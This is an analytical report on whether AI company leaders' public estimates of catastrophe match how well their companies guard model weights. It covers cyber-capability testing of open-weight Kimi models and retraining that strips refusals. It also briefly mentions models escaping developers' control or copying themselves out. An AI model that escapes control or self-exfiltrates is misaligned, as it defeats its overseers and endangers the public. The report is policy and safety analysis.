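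*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. Moonshot published the weights anyway, though K3's hacking ability was not exceptional compared with that of the best models of the time.

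Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was a harder case. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to keep its general coding skills. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The measures therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

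Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weaker rule than a danger threshold, because it lets Moonshot publish a very dangerous model if someone else has already built one at least as dangerous.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and Maier noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that nobody outside the company could then check its figures. Moonshot released the weights in November. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), no open-weight model had reached this level before, although neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete the institute's hardest network.

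Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to invited users, but five months after Mythos 5 appeared, anyone with enough hardware could download Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, a model of similar ability. Moonshot followed its own rule, since stronger closed models existed by then, but K3.1 Pro would probably have rated above High on OpenAI's scale.

Moonshot deserves some credit for reducing one of its model's capabilities and publishing the difference. It may also have been responding to the Chinese government, which a week earlier had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software.

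| Model | How far behind the best closed models | Developer's own limit | Published testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | At least four months | Below High, even after harmful retraining | Harmful retraining in biology and hacking, with outside review |
| Grok 2.5, August 2025 | About a year | Probably below, judging by its age | No harmful retraining |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Behind, by an unclear margin | Unclear | No assessment against Meta's framework |
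| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About five months in hacking | Within its rule against extending the frontier | Moonshot's hacking test, with and without filtering |

Of the leaders behind these models, Musk has given some of the starkest warnings, yet his company published some of the least testing. Publishing so little testing is better evidence that his conduct falls short of his words than releasing an old model is.

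### Safe to publish now, perhaps not later

A leader can say without contradiction that today's model is safe to publish and that a later one may not be. Özcan and colleagues recommend a version of this position for the whole industry, under which developers may publish a model only with credible evidence that they can control its risks. A leader who holds this position would not mind much if someone stole the model the day before its release, and would have no safety reason to guard it heavily.

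Publishing a model of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a leader doesn't believe the warnings, because a leader who does believe them could also publish it. The evidence would be much stronger if a company published a model that it had placed above its own danger threshold. None of the three American companies is known to have done so.

The position has two weaknesses. The first is that retraining can undo safeguards, as OpenAI's experiment showed. Even ordinary retraining for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident. The second is that evidence for the benefits of removing dangerous material before training is limited. This safeguard should be harder to get around, because prompts can't easily draw out knowledge a model never had. But OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training and found no substantial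 difference in biological ability between that model and o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. Moonshot's filtering had a clearer effect on hacking ability, but its figures don't show how much of that ability someone could restore by retraining K3.1 Pro on the missing material.

Tests before release also can't show the effect of better retraining methods developed later. OpenAI tested with its best techniques of 2025, but an attacker in 2028 will be able to use newer ones, and could train the old weights on answers from much stronger models.

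The other weakness is that the company that wants to publish a model also decides how much danger is acceptable, so it can set the threshold high enough to allow publication. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protection of Claude Opus 4 because of worries about biological weapons. That same month, DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of abilities. The Centre for Future Generations uses this comparison to show that one company can publish what another considers too risky, though it acknowledges that a general index doesn't measure what Anthropic was worried about.

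Other companies' open-weight releases also limit how long a theft matters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap in general ability at four to eight months. A gang that stole Mythos 5 in June would have had about a five-month advantage over one that waited for K3.1 Pro. The gang could still do enormous damage in five months with a tool that few defenders have, but someone who expects an open equivalent by winter can reasonably think that guarding the weights delays the harm but does not fully prevent it. A sincere leader therefore has one more reason to spend less on security than the critics expect, at least for abilities that others will soon release.

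### Openness as protection against catastrophe

Some people who fear a catastrophe think openness makes one less likely. When Musk and Sam Altman were founding OpenAI in 2015, Musk argued that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would hold its power alone. Publishing weights is a precaution for someone who most fears a company or government having AI that nobody else can match.

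Open weights can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital or power company can run an open model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to a developer, and no supplier can withdraw it. AISI adds that some safety research, including part of its own, is possible only with access to the weights.

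The argument that open models help defenders is much stronger for hacking than for biology, because a software company can fix a flaw that an open model finds and send the repair to millions of computers within days, while nobody can protect people exposed to a new pathogen that way. Even in hacking, defenders do better if they have some time with a new ability before attackers get it. AISI therefore regards the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time to prepare, and a cautious supporter of openness could favour publishing models after a delay.

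Releasing weights also spreads power less evenly than its supporters hope. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each took up as much space as those in gpt-oss, just storing them in memory would take about 19 chips of the kind that runs gpt-oss-120b. Companies, governments and well-funded criminals can afford that, but most people can't. A developer that publishes only models it has already replaced also keeps most of its advantage. Musk's releases did little to spread power, and xAI hindered that goal by banning the use of Grok 2.5 to train other large models.

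A developer could sincerely believe that open release is safer. That would explain why it published a model it considered powerful, but not why it guarded a closed model poorly. Theft secretly gives the model to a single government or gang while defenders and everyone else go without, which is the concentration of power that believers in openness fear. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their best models, so neither can use the case for openness to excuse weak protection of them.

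## Security ratings set beside leaders' catastrophe estimates

If leaders acted on what they say about catastrophe, those who think it most likely should run the companies that guard their weights best. Ranking companies by their leaders' public estimates of the probability of catastrophe should then give roughly the same order as ranking them by security rating. This is hard to test because only two of the five best-known leaders have given a clear number, and the public ratings mostly measure what companies have written about security.

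### What the leaders have said

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given the highest figure of the five. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. He didn't define the phrase, which could cover human extinction, a lasting dictatorship or something less permanent. In a 2023 podcast interview, he had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%.

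Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that there was a 20% chance of "annihilation". Annihilation is a narrower and worse outcome than the one Amodei estimated. Musk had said 10 or 20% the year before.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declines to give a number because he thinks it would suggest a precision that nobody has. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". Sam Altman's best-known statements contain no number either. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and that May he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

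Mark Zuckerberg did not sign it. In 2017 he called people who promoted doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". He later became more cautious about which models Meta should publish, but he did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

The leaders made these statements before the 2026 models that their companies treat as capable of dangerous hacking, so they may be more worried now. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also disagree less about policy than about the likelihood of catastrophe. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Each wanted other well-resourced companies, in China as well as the United States, to stop at the same time.

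### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. They relied on public evidence up to 3 June and on a survey that five of the companies answered.

The index does not score weight security. The institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. The closest measure is the grade for safety frameworks, where reviewers credited Google DeepMind for tying its commitments to RAND's security levels. But that grade also covers how a company identifies risks and who has the authority to stop a release, and each reviewer decides how much each factor counts.

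The index's overall grade would be the wrong measure to use here because one of its indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Loud warnings from a leader therefore tend to raise the company's grade, so the grade partly reflects the same warnings it would be compared with.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) come closer to rating security in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, and they scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covers "containment measures", security controls that stop people from stealing a model or stop the model from copying itself out. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it has moderately good coverage with important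 gaps, and 100% means its coverage could hardly be better.

They took each framework at face value. A company with good security and a short document can therefore score below one with poor security and a long document, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They also judged Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so their score for Anthropic does not reflect its later decision to stop promising protection against states on its own. (SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the scores in the table below are from this study.)

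A developer's score also depends on which part of its framework is rated. OpenAI gets 40% for describing its security measures but 10% for saying how strong they need to be, because it doesn't name the attackers they should stop. DeepMind and Meta both get 75% on the second criterion, but 25% and 10% respectively for describing their measures. An observer could therefore make OpenAI look better or worse than Meta by choosing which criterion to cite.

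AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's site, uses a much harder test. It rates companies on whether they are preparing to protect their weights and code against the most capable states by the time AI greatly speeds up research, a level of security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL5. This category makes up 12% of the total score in the July 2025 scorecard (AI Lab Watch, 2025). No company scored above 5% on it, so the differences between companies are tiny. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site that September, so the scores don't reflect later work such as the draft SL5 standard or Anthropic's research into stronger protection.

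Rating how well companies actually protect their model weights would need inspectors inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify safety and security claims through deep, secure access to unpublished company information. Observers also can't rank companies by how often their weights are stolen, because there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

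### The two columns together

The table lists the leaders roughly in order of how likely they seem to think a catastrophe is. The order of the last three is a judgement based on their wording.

| Leader and company | Estimate or closest statement | Safety framework grade, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Written security measures, Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Preparation for extreme security, AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
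|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) | B− | 40% | 3% |
| Musk, xAI | 20% chance of "annihilation" (February 2025) | D | 0% | 0% |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No number; "probably non-negligible" (July 2025) | C | 25% | 5% |
| Altman, OpenAI | No number; bad case is "lights out for all of us" (January 2023) | C+ | 40% | 0% |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | No number; doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" (2017) | C− | 10% | 0% |

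The security ratings match the leaders' catastrophe estimates at the top and bottom of the list of estimates, but match badly in between. Amodei gives the highest estimate, and Anthropic ranks first or joint first on two of the three ratings and second on the other. Zuckerberg seems the least worried, and Meta does poorly. But Musk gives the second-highest estimate, and xAI ranks last or joint last on all three ratings.

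If the ratings matched the leaders' estimates, the company with the more worried leader would have the better rating in each pair of companies. The five companies make ten pairs. On the safety framework grades, six pairs fit this prediction and four don't. On written security measures, five fit, four don't and one is a tie. If the five grades were shuffled at random, at least six pairs would fit about 41% of the time, so this result is close to what one would expect if the estimates and ratings were unrelated.

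Three of the four misses involve Musk. Without xAI, five of the remaining six pairs fit on the safety framework grades. But with only four companies, a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six, and dropping a case because it doesn't fit is poor practice.

Even a strong relationship would be hard to see with only five companies. The company with the more worried leader would need the higher security rating in at least nine of the ten possible pairs, a result that would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The table therefore can't rule out that worried leaders protect their weights better. It can't support the critics' general claim either, because critics who cite xAI would also have to account for Anthropic.

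The agreement between the ratings shouldn't add much confidence in either. The Future of Life Institute based its safety framework indicators on SaferAI's and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. Two organisations that ask similar questions about the same documents will often reach similar answers and make similar mistakes.

### Other reasons for the differences

Large technology companies had strong security long before AI catastrophe was a widespread concern. Among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%, followed by Microsoft at 49%. Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on its security and names specific encryption standards. Both companies sell cloud computing to customers who demand strong security, and neither has a chief executive known for predicting disaster. Adding them to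 the table would weaken the match further, but that would reflect their cloud business more than anyone's beliefs.

Google should have the same advantage, but DeepMind's score for security measures is lower than Anthropic's. This may be partly because Google is modest in its claims, and a company that claims only what it can support will look worse on paper than one that claims more. When xAI claimed to be secure against non-state thieves, AI Lab Watch pointed out that such security is unusual for a technology company and that even Google doesn't claim it.

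xAI, at the other extreme, was only two years old when the SaferAI researchers and Stein-Perlman assessed it. It could not inherit decades of defences as DeepMind could. That excuses some of the gap but not all of it, because Anthropic is also young and its framework says far more.

Anthropic also has a reason to publish long documents about its precautions, because it recruits staff and wins customers partly by presenting itself as the careful company. Raters who rely on documents will give it high marks even if its weights are no better protected than those of a rival that publishes less. Anthropic's leader also gives the highest catastrophe estimate, so disclosure alone could produce some of the match between ratings and estimates in the table.

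The little evidence about actual protection supports this suspicion. The security reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same level, although Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and Altman gives no number. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, and thought that Anthropic was adequately protected against criminal groups if the company's claims were true. So Anthropic may once have been ahead, but his comparison also depended on what the companies had published.

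However, a company that worries about spies has a good reason not to describe its defences, and raters will mark it down for this. That may explain some missing details at every company. It is a weak excuse for xAI, which said in its framework what kind of thief it would stop but named no measure that would do so. A company can describe its precautions in general terms without helping thieves, as Amazon and Anthropic have done.

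xAI's silence also extends well beyond security. It did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, the first time it had failed to do so, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its own framework had promised. Musk is therefore the critics' best case among the five, and his release of older models with little published testing points the same way.

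Even so, Musk's case doesn't prove that he disbelieves in the danger. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it turned out otherwise he would at least like to be alive to see it. That sounds more like someone who believes in the danger and has resigned himself to it. Though hardly more reassuring, resignation would explain the poor precautions about as well as insincerity does.

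The estimates are the weakest part of the comparison. The gap between Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% is smaller than the range each man has given. The two figures describe different events, and neither has a time frame. Both men were answering an interviewer's question, and nobody has published a calculation behind either figure.

A leader's estimate may already take security into account, because someone who expects the industry to protect its models well should think a catastrophe less likely. For example, a chief executive who would say 30% if the weights were easy to steal might say 15% because the company has spent heavily on guarding them. In the table, this leader would look less worried than Amodei and more careful, which would count against the prediction even though the leader had acted as someone who believes the models are dangerous should act.

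### From an estimate to a reason to guard weights

Even if none of these problems existed and everyone meant the same thing by their number, an estimate of catastrophe wouldn't be enough to determine how much a company should spend on protecting its weights. Much of the estimate may reflect dangers that don't require a theft, such as a model escaping its developers' control.

If one fifth of the danger in Amodei's 25% estimate came through stolen weights, the chance of a catastrophe by that route would be 5%. The one fifth is only an illustration. Amodei has never published such a breakdown, and the fraction could easily be a tenth or a half.

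Five per cent is still far higher than the risks that other industries pay to reduce. In its guidance on the design of large airliners (Advisory Circular 25.1309), the US Federal Aviation Administration expects a failure that would cause a catastrophic crash to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the chance of one such failure over its life is about one in 13,000, and 5% is more than 600 times as large. The FAA assumes an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, which together come to about 0.75% over its life. Manufacturers install duplicate systems and test them for years to stay within these limits, and the accident they are trying to prevent would kill a few hundred people.

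Aircraft makers don't spend on safety out of conviction alone. They can't sell an airliner in the United States until the regulator certifies it, and their competitors have to meet the same standard. Nobody certifies a frontier developer's weight security before the company sells its model. The comparison shows that a society that took a 5% risk seriously would spend a great deal to reduce it, but a single company might not do so for commercial reasons, because its rivals don't bear the same cost.

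The 5% risk comes from theft of any developer's weights, but a company can protect only its own. Its reason to spend on security therefore depends on its share of the risk and how far stronger security would reduce it. If a quarter of the risk comes from Anthropic's models, its share is 1.25 percentage points. If much better security would halve that, Anthropic could lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points, provided thieves didn't steal a similar model from another developer instead.

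A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at only 10%, but thinks half of that risk comes from stolen weights, also arrives at 5%. The remaining steps are the same, so this leader has as much reason to protect the weights as the one who said 25%. Ranking leaders by their overall estimates of catastrophe can therefore give the wrong order for how much reason they have to protect weights, even if all of them are sincere and rational.

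The division also understates the value of security to someone who mainly fears losing control of a model, because barriers against thieves can also help contain the model. Stein-Perlman considers theft and models with unintended goals much bigger problems than customers misusing a model through the developer's service. A leader who agreed with him would have reason to spend more on security than the one-fifth share suggests.

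Musk might benefit most from this arithmetic, if thieves would rather steal from the leading developers than from xAI. If one fifth of his 20% chance of annihilation comes from theft, and xAI's weights account for only a twentieth of that share, the risk from theft of xAI's weights is 0.2%. Halving it would lower the chance of annihilation by 0.1 percentage points, which would still save an average of about eight million lives in a world of eight billion people. A leader who took the 20% literally would have ample reason to buy much better protection, even for a model that most thieves considered their second choice.
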